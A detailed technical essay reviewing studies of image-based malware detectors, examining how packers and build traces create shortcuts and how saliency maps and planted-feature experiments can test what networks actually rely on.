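Mirroring the image scrambles most instructions and text strings, yet performance fell by only about four percentage points. Flipping the image from top to bottom keeps the bytes within each row in order, so most instructions survive, but performance fell by about 60 points. This network's training data contained no mirrored images, so it had not been trained to ignore the direction of the bytes.

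Tănăsescu reasonably concludes that the network uses vertical position as a stand-in for file structure. But flipping an image both moves every section and reverses every vertical transition, so padding that was above a block of code is now below it. Because ResNet-18 averages its last layer over all positions, the reversal is a serious alternative explanation. Moving whole sections without reversing their rows would help separate the two effects.

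The rotation result is harder to interpret because rotation slants every horizontal band and usually leaves blank corners. Moderate brightness changes altered nearly every byte value but barely affected accuracy, which again suggests that the network did not need the exact bytes.

Accuracy on flipped images rose to nearly 100 percent when Tănăsescu included some distorted images in the training set. The images therefore contain enough information to classify the programs without relying on the usual row order. The first network relied on that order because nothing in its training discouraged doing so.

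### Packing as a shortcut

Packing changes both layout and texture, so a detector can easily learn to associate it with malware. In *L(a)ying in (Test)Bed*, Beppler, Botacin and colleagues (2019) warned that results on malware families from biased datasets do not carry over to practice. The choice of samples can introduce such a bias unintentionally. If 90 percent of the malware in a collection is packed and only 10 percent of the benign files are, a detector that calls every packed file malicious will be 90 percent accurate on equal numbers of malicious and benign files.

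Packing is fairly easy to recognise in an image. In *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Lashkari (2025) trained two networks to distinguish packed from unpacked programs, and both were about 96 percent accurate. A malware detector could learn the same distinction if packing helped to predict the labels.

Some experiments may allow this shortcut. *A Method for Packed (and Unpacked) Malware Detection* generated packed malware with three packers, MPRESS, BEP and gzexe, and then trained networks to separate malicious from trusted programs. If the trusted programs stayed unpacked, a network could catch all the packed malware just by recognising the packers.

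An obvious remedy is to pack both classes equally often. *ViPER* (2026) comes close, with 76.20 percent of its 100,000 malicious files and 73.08 percent of its 100,000 benign files packed. Calling every packed file malicious and every unpacked file benign would be right for 76.20 percent of the malware and 26.92 percent of the benign files, or 51.6 percent overall, which is hardly better than guessing.

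Even if benign and malicious files are packed at equal rates, the two classes may use different packers. Alkhateeb and colleagues built a collection with similar numbers of packed benign and packed malicious files, but the benign ones were packed with 26 packers and the malicious ones with only six of those. A malware detector trained on these 9,420 packed files could call a file malicious whenever it recognised one of the six shared packers. It would then be right about all 4,531 malicious files and 2,773 of the 4,889 benign ones, or 77.5 percent overall, without using anything about the programs inside. Alkhateeb and colleagues avoided this problem because they trained their networks to recognise packing, not malware.

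The packing labels may also be wrong. *ViPER* relies on Detect It Easy, a tool that recognises packers partly by known signatures. Alkhateeb and colleagues made small changes, such as renaming functions and adding a compression step, to Lime Crypter, a packer popular with criminals. Detect It Easy then failed to identify it in every file.

Kalapala and Zhang (2026), in *Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, tested the shortcut more directly by adding more and more packed benign files to an image-based detector's training data. At first the detector became better at recognising benign files, as one would expect if it had previously treated packing as a sign of malware. Later its performance became unstable, which Kalapala and Zhang attribute to packing artefacts dominating what the network had learned. Their explanation is plausible, but changes in performance don't show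 which features the network used.

The problem also affects detectors that don't use images, though images may make it worse. Rietveldt cites a 2025 comparison by Gibert and colleagues in which detectors based on greyscale images performed worst of the static methods on packed files. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) studied static detectors that use short byte sequences, instructions and lists of imported functions. When both the malicious and benign classes contained packed files, the detectors' decisions depended mainly on metadata and encoding patterns.

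In one run, a sequence of six bytes accounted for 0.555 of the total feature importance. It appeared in 2,789 benign files and only 180 malicious ones, so the detector was partly using it to recognise benign files. Other important sequences look like fragments of text in the two-byte encoding that Windows uses for items such as version information. Instructions also mattered in another run, where a sequence of four had an importance of 0.202.

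### Were the packers new to the network?

A detector that has learned something beyond the packers in its training data should still work on a packer it has never seen. In their second experiment, Kalapala and Zhang found that their detector performed well on packers from its training data but far worse on new ones. Alkhateeb and colleagues, by contrast, report that their networks generalise well to unknown packers. The two studies tested different things, although Rietveldt treats them as opposing evidence.

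| Study | What the network had to decide | Packer in the test | In the training data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalapala and Zhang | Malicious or benign | Several tested | No | Collapse |
| Alkhateeb and colleagues | Packed or unpacked | Modified Lime Crypter | No | Most packed files recognised |
| Brosolo and colleagues | Which of 15 families | UPX | Yes, in some files | F1 fell from 87.8 to 35.7 percent |
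| Rietveldt | Which of 14 classes | Eleven packing settings | No | F1 from 0.002 to 0.744 |

Lime Crypter is not among the packers Alkhateeb and colleagues used for training, so it was new to their networks. But it was the only new packer, and it wraps every program in the same kind of unpacking routine. The test set had 2,866 packed and 3,661 unpacked files, all benign.

The networks could do well just by recognizing that a file looked packed, and the kind of static they had learned from 26 other packers would help with that. The test contained no malware, so it can't show whether an image-based detector could distinguish malicious from benign programs packed with Lime Crypter. DenseNet121, one of the two networks, was also much less confident on these files, with scores scattered between about 60 and 95 percent.

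Both results can therefore be correct. Packed files from different tools may look similar enough for a network to recognise packing in general, even though the features it uses to recognise malware fail on a new packer.

### The same programs packed in eleven ways

Rietveldt's experiment shows in the most detail which changes matter. Using 10,010 unpacked programs and 9,725 packed ones, Rietveldt trained a separate ResNet-18 network for each of eleven packing settings and another for unpacked files. No program appeared in both the training and test sets, even in different packed versions, so a network could not score well by memorizing the original program.

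The settings that used XOR encryption (four kinds) or compression (zip and zlib) changed only the code section. The others, which used UPX, MPRESS or an obfuscation tool called Mangle, changed the layout of the whole file.

| Packing | F1 after training on the same packing | F1 after training on unpacked files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| XOR (four settings) | 0.992–0.995 | 0.646–0.744 |
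| zip | 0.998 | 0.713 |
| zlib | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| UPX, default | 0.947 | 0.002 |
| UPX, brute | 0.863 | 0.014 |
| UPX, LZMA | 0.796 | 0.018 |
| MPRESS | 0.997 | 0.097 |
| Mangle | 1.000 | 0.100 |

Networks trained and tested on the same packing scored almost perfectly, except with UPX. All the UPX errors involved four Linux families, and every other class scored 1.00. Across the three UPX settings, the networks recognised only 102 of 239 Gafgyt files and assigned 71 to Mirai and 66 to Tsunami. Rietveldt suggests that these files are too large to resize well, or that the families are too alike. A shortage of training files can't fully explain the errors, because the XOR networks had only slightly more and did much better.

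The last column shows scores on packing that the network had not seen in training. For the network trained on unpacked files, changing only the code section lowered the score by 26 to 35 points. Changing the whole layout, as UPX does, lowered it to nearly 0.01, while random guessing would score roughly 0.07. Putting every UPX file in the same class would also score about 0.01, so the network probably assigned nearly all these files to one or two classes.

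Rietveldt reports that networks trained on unpacked, XOR, zip or zlib files score at most 0.15 when transferred to a layout-changing packer, though two entries in the full results slightly exceed this, the higher at 0.166. Transfer between packers of the same kind was mixed. Networks trained on the default and brute settings of UPX transferred fairly well to each other's files, at 0.749 and 0.827, but those trained on MPRESS and Mangle did not transfer to anything else.

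These figures come from networks that were each trained on only one kind of packing. A network trained on many packers might handle a new one better, so the experiment shows what a network learns when its training doesn't force it to ignore the packing.

In the reverse test, a network trained only on programs whose code had been encrypted with random keys scored 0.975 on ordinary unpacked programs. Its training data contained no normal code sections, so it must have recognised the classes by the rest of the file, or by coarse patterns in the code that this kind of encryption leaves intact.

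### A bright region that can be covered at no cost

Rietveldt computed ScoreCAM maps for these networks and found that the code section was about as bright in zip and zlib files, where it contained compressed data, as in unpacked ones. To check whether the networks needed that data, Rietveldt replaced it with random noise. The F1 score stayed at 0.998 for zip and 1.000 for zlib. Noise over random regions of the same size lowered the scores to about 0.87.

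Rietveldt concludes that the networks do not use the compressed code and that brightness in a ScoreCAM map does not prove causation. The second conclusion is sound, but the test does not establish the first. Compressed data looks like random noise, so replacing it with noise changes almost every byte but leaves the picture looking much the same. The result shows that the networks did not need the exact bytes. They may still have used the noisy texture, in which case ScoreCAM would have highlighted it correctly.

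The mask also preserved the height of the noisy band. In these files, zero bytes fill the space that the code no longer needs after compression, and Rietveldt covered only the compressed data, not the zeros. The band's height depends on how much code a program has and how well it compresses, both of which can differ between families. The network could have used this height without relying on any particular byte.

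Different replacements would separate these possibilities.

| Replacement for the compressed data | Exact bytes | Noisy texture | Height of the noisy band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of the same length | Changed | Kept | Kept |
| Noise of a different length, with the zeros adjusted to fit | Changed | Kept | Changed |
| Zeros throughout | Changed | Removed | Removed |

If the second replacement lowered the score and the first did not, the height of the band would probably be the reason. The third could lower the score just because a code section full of zeros is unlike anything in the training data, so it would need its own control. Rietveldt acknowledges that networks trained on compressed code may have adapted to noise, and that zeros would introduce a different bias.

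Noise over the code in unpacked programs lowered the score to 0.67. The network trained on unpacked programs had a similar score, 0.713, on zip and zlib files. In both cases, static replaced the normal code. The scores could have fallen because information in the code was missing or because the static was unfamiliar. Networks trained on compressed code score nearly 1.000, so readable code is not necessary for classifying these programs.

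Rietveldt argues that networks rely more on the data sections when the code is scrambled. The evidence is good for XOR encryption with random keys, where covering the data lowered the score to 0.75, compared with about 0.95 for covering random regions of equal size. The evidence is weaker for zip, where the score was 0.83 with the data covered and 0.92 with random regions covered, and the 0.83 varied considerably between training runs.

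### Did the networks learn encryption keys?

XOR encryption compares the bits of each byte with those of a key and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same key again restores the original. Rietveldt used the same key for every file in two of the four settings and a random key in the other two.

Rietveldt found that the networks could use information from the encrypted code only when the key was fixed, and interpreted this as a sign that they "learn" fixed encryption keys. A simpler explanation is that a fixed key always turns the same code into the same encrypted bytes. Many Windows functions, for example, begin with the bytes 85, 139 and 236. With a key of one byte, they would change as follows:

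| Program | Key | Encrypted bytes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 15, 209, 182 |
| B | 90 | 15, 209, 182 |
| A | 51 | 102, 184, 223 |
| B | 200 | 157, 67, 36 |

With the fixed key of 90, both programs contain the bytes 15, 209 and 182. A network can learn this pattern like any other, without representing the number 90 or recovering the original code. With random keys, the two programs no longer share these bytes.

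The masking results also support only part of Rietveldt's claim. Noise over the encrypted code lowered the score to 0.954 and 0.879 in the two fixed-key settings, compared with about 0.975 in both random-key settings. The smaller of these differences is within the normal variation between training runs. Covering the data sections gave a clearer contrast, with scores of about 0.90 for fixed keys and 0.75 for random ones. The fixed-key networks therefore seem to use some information from outside the data sections, possibly repeated encrypted patterns.

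Their performance on unpacked files fits this explanation. The network trained with a simple fixed key scored 0.670, while the random-key network scored 0.975, as if the first had relied on patterns that only its key produces. But a network that had learned the key itself might also fail on unpacked files, so this result can't rule out that possibility.

A better test would train a network on several families in both encrypted and unencrypted form, and on one more family in unencrypted form only. The network should recognise that last family after encryption if it has learned how the key transforms code, but not if it has only memorised encrypted patterns.

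### High accuracy without the harmful code

Although these programs had been disarmed, Rietveldt's network for unpacked files scored 1.000, and the networks of de Jonge and Tănăsescu were more than 99.9 percent accurate. Two of the 14 classes are benign, so the networks also separated disarmed malware from harmless programs almost without error. An equally high score on live malware is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has found malicious code.

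The strength of this inference depends on how the malware was disarmed. Rietveldt writes that the harmful code was removed, while Tănăsescu writes that the payloads were disabled. A programmer can disable a function by ensuring that nothing calls it, which leaves its bytes in the file. Even if the function is removed, supporting code may remain, such as the strings and imported functions that an attack needs.

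The collection's file sizes are also artificial. Among the eight Windows classes, the median file size is 58 kB for Botnet and between 14 and 22 kB for the others, and sizes within each class vary by only a kilobyte or two. Under Nataraj's rules, a typical Botnet image is therefore 128 pixels wide, while a typical image from any other class is 64. Resizing stretches the two kinds of image differently, so a network could probably identify Botnet files by the stretching alone. Real malware families vary more in size, so a network might need better evidence to tell them apart.

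These experiments also do not show that a network trained on live malware would make no use of the harmful code. A network learns to use whatever helps during training, and harmful code might help if it were present. An experimenter could test this by training a detector on live malware and then running it on each file before and after disarming, with the rest of the file unchanged. If the classifications stayed the same, that would show the detector did not depend on the removed code.

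### When a build trace is good evidence

A defender of these networks can argue that using build traces is legitimate. Bálik and colleagues define a family partly by its development origin or toolkit, so the marks of a particular compiler or packer are part of what the label means. If a criminal group writes a packer that nobody else has, the packer's texture may identify the group's programs better than any single malicious function, which other groups could copy. A saliency map that highlights this texture would then point to real evidence of the program's family.

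The argument is weaker when many families use the same tool. UPX is free and common, so its texture can narrow down the candidates only if some families use it more than others. The argument fails when a family changes its tools. Rietveldt's programs kept their labels after packing with UPX, and an analyst would still want to know their families, but the score of the network trained on unpacked files fell from 1.000 to 0.002.

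The defence is harder to make for detection, because the trace must be rare in harmless software. Suppose a packer appears in 30 percent of the malware and 1 percent of the benign files in a training set with equal numbers of each. About 97 percent of files with this trace are malicious, so the detector learns to treat it as strong evidence of malware. On a computer with 10,000 benign programs and 10 malicious ones, the trace would appear in about 100 benign files and 3 malicious ones, so about 97 percent of the alarms it triggered would be false.

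Any evidence of malware, including a malicious pattern, is less reliable when malware is rare. But harmless programs seldom need code that, for instance, encrypts a user's documents and deletes the backups, and attackers can't omit that code without giving up the attack. They can change packers without changing the attack. A harmless developer can also start using the same packer at any time, which would cause more false alarms from a detector that relies on it, even if the malware didn't change.

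Some traces are still useful for detection. Legitimate developers have little reason to use a tool like Lime Crypter, so its presence is reasonable grounds for suspicion. The networks of Alkhateeb and colleagues recognised most files packed with the modified version, although Detect It Easy had failed on all of them. This suggests that image texture can still reveal a packer when signature matching fails. But those networks recognised packing, and *ViPER* classes 73 percent of its benign files as packed, including installers. Saliency maps for a detector that relied on such a texture could show the same bright patch for a harmless installer as for ransomware, and both maps could be faithful to the detector.

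## Experiments with a planted answer

To check whether a saliency map is right, an experimenter has to know what the network used, and nobody knows this for a detector trained on ordinary files. The experimenter can instead plant the answer by adding a feature to the training images and arranging the labels so that the network has to use it, and then check whether the map marks that feature.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the data, meaning the features that determine the label, from ground truth about the model, meaning the features that influenced its output. Labels made by hand provide ground truth about the data. In *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization*, Baral, Qian and colleagues (2026) used such labels, which marked malicious behaviours, to check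 which parts of a program their system had found. These labels are scarce. The tool in *MalLoc* (2025) identified 17 of the 66 functions in a real Android app as malicious, but nobody could calculate how many malicious functions it had missed, because the dataset does not mark the malicious code.

Even perfect labels of this sort would not show what a network used. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a viewer may wrongly accept a map because it highlights the expected object. A planted feature avoids this problem if the network depends on it.

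### Objects, scenes and backgrounds

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. Each network had ten labels to choose from, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. They then removed the object or replaced the scene with grey to check which part of the image each network needed to classify it.

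| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

A good map should therefore be much brighter on the object for the object network than for the scene network. Of the saliency maps tested, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference.

In a second experiment, Yang and Kim added a dog to every image of certain kinds of scene, varying the number of kinds from one to ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 percent. When seven or more kinds of scene had dogs, removing it had almost no effect on accuracy. The dog's brightness in Grad-CAM maps declined fairly closely with this effect, but guided backpropagation outlined the dog every time.

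In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97 percent of the backgrounds when no animal was present. They concluded that a correct map should mark only the background, and compared the maps from 15 methods with two versions of that answer. The first version spread the weight over the whole background, and the second adjusted the weight to match the method's own map of the background without an animal.

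All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second version, where 1 is a perfect match. But the method that scored 0.98 scored only 0.075 on the first version. The second version's answer comes partly from the method being tested, so a high score may mean only that adding an animal hardly changes the map.

A deeper flaw in the experiment is that a map marking the animal might have been right. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same dataset and found that it could classify the images from either the animal alone or the background alone. They raise a similar objection to the dog experiment, because a network can always recognise a bamboo forest by the bamboo. Yang and Kim did at least measure how much accuracy fell without the dog.

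### Forcing the network to use the feature

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by making the original pictures useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species, gave each photograph a new label at random, and changed only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. The bird no longer predicts the label, so a network that ignores the watermark should be right half the time. More generally, if each image keeps its original label with probability *r*, the expected accuracy without the planted feature is at most

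max(*r*, 1 − *r*).

With 200 test images and random labels, the probability of guessing at least 190 correctly is below 1 in 10⁴³, so a network that scores 95 percent must be using the planted feature.

They trained 100 networks with five kinds of change, including blur, noise and watermarks, and 70 of the networks scored above 95 percent. For these they calculated the share of the map's weight in the changed region:

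share of weight = Σ |s(i)| over the changed region / Σ |s(i)| over the whole image

where s(i) is the score of pixel *i*. Since everything outside the region was uninformative, this share should have been close to 100 percent. SHAP did best, but averaged only 69 percent on regions that covered 40 percent of the image. A map that spread its weight evenly would have scored 40 percent. SHAP was better than that, but almost a third of its weight fell on parts of the image that carried no information about the label.

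The maps were often worse at marking the absence of a watermark than its presence. A network can reasonably classify an image as negative because a corner has no watermark, and the correct map would then mark the empty corner. The same difficulty could affect malware detectors. If a network classifies a file as benign because its image lacks a packer's static, the map may have nothing to mark.

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used a different method, backdoors, to force networks to depend on a feature. They trained 36 networks so that a small patch, called a trigger, made the network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. They then drew a box around the brightest part of each map and measured overlap and recovery rate. Overlap is the area shared by the box and the trigger, divided by the area the two cover together. The recovery rate is the share of images that the network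 classified correctly after the researchers restored the original pixels inside the box.

For ResNet-50 with a trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had these scores:

| Width of trigger | Overlap | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 40 pixels | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 60 pixels | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The low overlap for the smallest trigger is expected with a coarse grid. In an image 224 pixels wide, each Grad-CAM cell covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and the trigger covers 400, so a box around the right cell would have an overlap of only 0.39.

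LIME had the highest recovery rate for most of the networks with several triggers, and Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME could reveal the whole trigger. However, its overlap was sometimes as low as 0.13. A high recovery rate does not show that a method has located the trigger precisely, because a box around the entire image would also restore every trigger pixel.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

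In all these experiments, the person judging the map knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether maps would help someone who did not. They planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images from other classes and measured how often the network switched to the planted class. They classed a network as using the shortcut if this rate was above 85 percent, and as normal if it was below 10 percent.

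The task was to estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray. The normal networks were an important control. The table compares the saliency maps for X-rays containing the tag with an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
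| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag even when the network did not use it, in some cases almost as clearly as in the middle column, so that column alone does not show that the maps had exposed the shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's dependence on blur.

To imitate a user who does not suspect a shortcut, the researchers compared the two networks' maps of images without the tag. They argue that the maps were too similar to alert anyone. The evidence is mixed, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on the bone-age task, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. The maps differed, but a user with only one network would have no second map to compare, and a map of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

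In an accompanying study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a network for use. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps did not clearly reject the networks that used a shortcut, even when told which shortcuts to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to compare explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and its results are more favorable to some methods. Neither result helps an analyst who has a single detector and no idea what it might have learned.

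### Bright because it is conspicuous

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest evidence yet that a planted feature may be bright in a saliency map for the wrong reason. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog images and 20 percent of the cat images. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

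The first network used the watermark. Its score was 0.92 on images with the same 80–20 pattern but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. This score is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen dog image as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat image.

The maps hardly reflected the difference. In all three settings, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average weight when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Across the first two settings, the watermark's presence explained 61 to 70 percent of the variation in this measure, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2 or 3 percent. The maps gave the watermark even more weight for networks trained without watermarks.

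Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness scale, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures and the accuracy stayed essentially the same, but two methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, went from giving the watermark extra weight to giving it less than usual.

These results have limits. The five methods did not include Grad-CAM, which had separated Yang and Kim's two networks fairly well. The researchers also ignored the signs of the scores, which might have shown whether the watermark counted as evidence for a dog. And a network may need to respond to an uninformative watermark in order to discount it and classify the animal underneath.

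The reversal test would suit malware images, where padding is usually 0 and some filler is 255, and it doesn't require retraining. The network gives the same output if an experimenter replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x, reverses the filler around the image's edges in the same way, reverses the signs of the first layer's weights and adjusts that layer's constants. Any change in the map then comes from the numbering alone. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would pass automatically because the activations in later layers stay the same, but methods that multiply by the pixel value could fail.

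The 2020 experiment with birds and dogs is now mainly of historical interest, because random labels provide a more certain correct answer. Yang and Kim's rankings are also dated, but their idea of training two networks on the same images remains useful, especially after the findings of Clark and colleagues. A planted feature that is bright in one network's map is convincing evidence only if it is much less bright for a network trained on labels that the feature does not help predict.

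*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some of them very small, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, which makes it hard for a coarse map to score well by chance. Planted answers can also help check other tests. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a network with a known shortcut to confirm that a new faithfulness test ranked explanation methods sensibly.

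### The nearest work on malware

Searches of arXiv found no experiment of this kind on malware images or raw program bytes, although one may have appeared elsewhere. The closest work is *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025). It applied Integrated Gradients to two detectors that read raw bytes, MalConv and BBDNN, and measured how much weight fell on parts of the file that should not matter, such as the slack space between sections.

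| Detector | Files | Weight on slack | Weight on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 25.7% | 53.9% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 9.1% | 51.1% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 40.8% | 48.0% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 11.2% | 55.3% |

Perasso and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely partly on empty space. They may well be right, but they assume that Integrated Gradients is correct, and a planted answer would test that assumption. They also did not adjust for the size of each region, so a file with more slack could receive more weight there by chance. All 210 benign files came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, where many programs probably share a build process. The weight on overlays was zero, but most files were longer than the one megabyte that MalConv reads, so many overlays may never have reached the network.

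### A crossed design for malware images

An experiment on malware images could independently vary whether a program contains a harmful function and which of two build traces it has. A harmless routine can stand in for the harmful function, such as one that encrypts a block of the program's own memory and discards the result. Programs without this routine should have an ordinary one of the same length in the same place, such as one that calculates a checksum, so that the network can't tell the two groups apart by file size. The build trace could be a block of compiler-generated data in format A or format B, also of equal length.

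Each base program then exists in four versions:

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| With the function | Training | Reversed test |
| Without the function | Reversed test | Training |

A file is labeled "malicious" if it contains the function. In training, every malicious file has trace A and every benign file has trace B, so the network could fit the labels equally well by learning either the function or the trace. The reversed test swaps the traces. A network that relies on the function should still classify the files correctly, while one that relies on the trace should get nearly all of them wrong.

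The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 base programs, and the experimenter uses 800 for training and the other 200 for testing. Each test program has four versions, which gives 800 test files, 200 of each version. The table shows how many files of each version three imaginary networks classify as malicious.

| Test files | Function-reliant | Trace-reliant | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
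| Function, trace A | 190 | 194 | 198 |
| Function, trace B | 186 | 10 | 120 |
| No function, trace A | 12 | 188 | 110 |
| No function, trace B | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| **Accuracy, same pairing as in training** | 95.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| **Accuracy, reversed pairing** | 93.5% | 5.5% | 52.5% |

On files with the same pairing as in training, the trace-reliant network looks slightly better than the function-reliant one. The reversed files clearly distinguish the two. The four counts show that the third network responds strongly to both features, even though its score of 52.5 percent is about what guessing would produce.

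To measure each response, the experimenter can average the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed. Writing each version's rate of malicious verdicts as *m*:

effect of function = ½ × [m(function, A) − m(no function, A) + m(function, B) − m(no function, B)]

effect of trace = ½ × [m(function, A) − m(function, B) + m(no function, A) − m(no function, B)]

For the third network, the effect of the function is ½ × [(198 − 110) + (120 − 4)]/200 = 0.51, or 51 percentage points, and the effect of the trace is 46 points. For the trace-reliant network, the effect of the function is 2.5 points and the effect of the trace is 91.5 points.

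Nothing in the training data favours the function over the trace, so a network that uses the trace has not made a mistake by the standard of those data. The experiment shows which feature the network learns more readily. To find out how strong a coincidence has to be before the network relies on it, the experimenter could weaken the link in training, so that 90 or 70 percent of the malicious files have trace A and the same share of benign files have trace B. The experimenter should also repeat the training several times, because equally accurate networks can learn different features.

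### The map's own test

The crossed test establishes what the network relies on without using a saliency map. To test the map, the experimenter needs two more networks and must be certain what each relies on. Both are trained on all four versions in equal numbers, one to detect whether the function is present and the other to distinguish trace A from trace B.

Because every base program occurs in all four versions, nothing else in the file predicts either label. Each network can therefore beat 50 percent accuracy only by using the feature that determines its label, which is the function for one and the trace for the other. This design combines Yang and Kim's paired networks with the guarantee that Zhou and colleagues obtained from random labels. Each network also serves as the control for the other, because the feature that determines one network's label carries no information about the other's.

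The map must be fine enough to show the planted bytes. Suppose each file has 50,176 bytes and makes an image 224 pixels square, with one byte per pixel. The function and the trace each fill ten complete rows, or 2,240 bytes, which is 4.5 percent of the image. Each block starts at the top of a row of cells. Before any smoothing, the largest share of weight that a map could place on one block is:

| Grid of the map | Pixel rows in each cell | Largest possible share on the block |
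|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 32 | 31% |
| 14 by 14 | 16 | 63% |
| 28 by 28 | 8 | 100% |

With the usual 7 by 7 grid, even a perfect map would place 69 percent of its weight on the wrong bytes. The experimenter could instead use an occlusion map that covers ten rows at a time, or an earlier layer, though an earlier layer's activations are less directly tied to the score. Larger planted blocks would also work, but they would be less like real functions.

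Suppose the 28 by 28 maps give these results, which are again invented:

| Network | Weight on the function block | Weight on the trace block |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the function | 40% | 12% |
| Learns the trace | 15% | 38% |

The function network has no use for the trace, yet its map gives the trace block 12 percent of the saliency, well above the block's 4.5 percent share of the image. The excess must come from something else, such as a sharp boundary around the block. The difference between the other network's 38 percent and this 12 percent is therefore better evidence that the map responds to what the network has learned. If the two figures had been 38 and 35, the map would be nearly useless for this purpose, even if the block looked bright.

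The same rows should count as the planted region in every version. A network can classify a file as benign because the checksum routine is present or because the encryption routine is absent, and both depend on the bytes in those rows.

### Exact bytes, texture or position

A saliency map that locates the right block doesn't show which property of the block the network used. An experimenter can investigate this by replacing the block in the test images, without retraining the network, and changing one property at a time. For example, Rietveldt overwrote compressed code with noise, which preserved the texture.

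Three replacements are especially useful. The experimenter can replace packed data with packed data of the same length from an unrelated program, so that the bytes change but still look like static. Shuffling the original bytes changes only their order. Moving the block to another part of the image changes its position but not its contents. The block should move by a whole number of rows, because any other distance would also change which bytes lie above one another.

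A dry run of the kind that Zhou and colleagues recommend would show whether these replacements work. The experimenter plants a single property, trains a network that has to use it, and checks whether accuracy changes as expected:

| Planted property | Similar data from another program | Same bytes, shuffled | Same block, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sequence of bytes | Falls | Falls | Stays |
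| Stripes from records of equal length | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| An unusual mix of byte values | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Distance from the top of the file | Stays | Stays | Falls |

"Similar data" has to share the relevant texture. For the striped block, this means other records of the same length. Shuffling is informative for code and tables but not for well-encrypted data, which looks like static before and after.

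A network that ignores the block would also produce the results in the third row. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter can replace the block with data that has a different mix of byte values, then make the same replacement elsewhere in the file. If accuracy falls only when the block is replaced, that would show that the block mattered.

The experimenter can make these edits to the picture alone, leaving the header and everything else unchanged. Moving a section in the program itself also requires changing the section table, and the network might respond to that change. Training can also affect the result for position. Rietveldt suggests shifting images slightly during training instead of mirroring them. Small shifts would keep the bytes in order and discourage the network from tying a pattern to one exact column.

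### Matched benign files and later malware

In the crossed design, each malicious file has a benign twin that differs only in the planted function. Real malware has no such twin, but an experimenter can choose benign files with similar compilers, packers, sizes and dates. For example, the experimenter should compare malicious installers with benign installers and make files packed with UPX equally common in both classes.

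A simple way to check the match is to train a small model on only each file's compiler, packer, size and date. If it classifies 80 percent of the files correctly when guessing would get 50 percent, the classes still differ in ways unrelated to the malicious code, and an image detector could use the same differences.

Matching makes the test stricter than everyday use because a detector can no longer benefit from recognising a packer used by criminals. This helps researchers find out what else the detector has learned, but a detector's accuracy on the matched test is not an estimate of its performance on customers' computers.

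When an experimenter divides files into training and test sets at random, near-copies from the same month can end up in both. A time-ordered split trains the detector on files up to a certain date and tests it on later ones, which are what a detector faces in use. Both periods must include benign files and malware. RawMal-TF doesn't meet this requirement because its benign files are years older than its malware. Some families, such as Vtflooder in VX-Zoo, can't be split by year.

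Accuracy may fall on later files because a compiler or packer has changed or because the malware does something new, and a time-ordered split alone cannot distinguish these causes. To test for the first, the experimenter could rebuild some of the older programs with the newer tools. The rebuilt programs still do the same things, so if accuracy falls on them too, the tools are a likely cause.

### Limits of planted features

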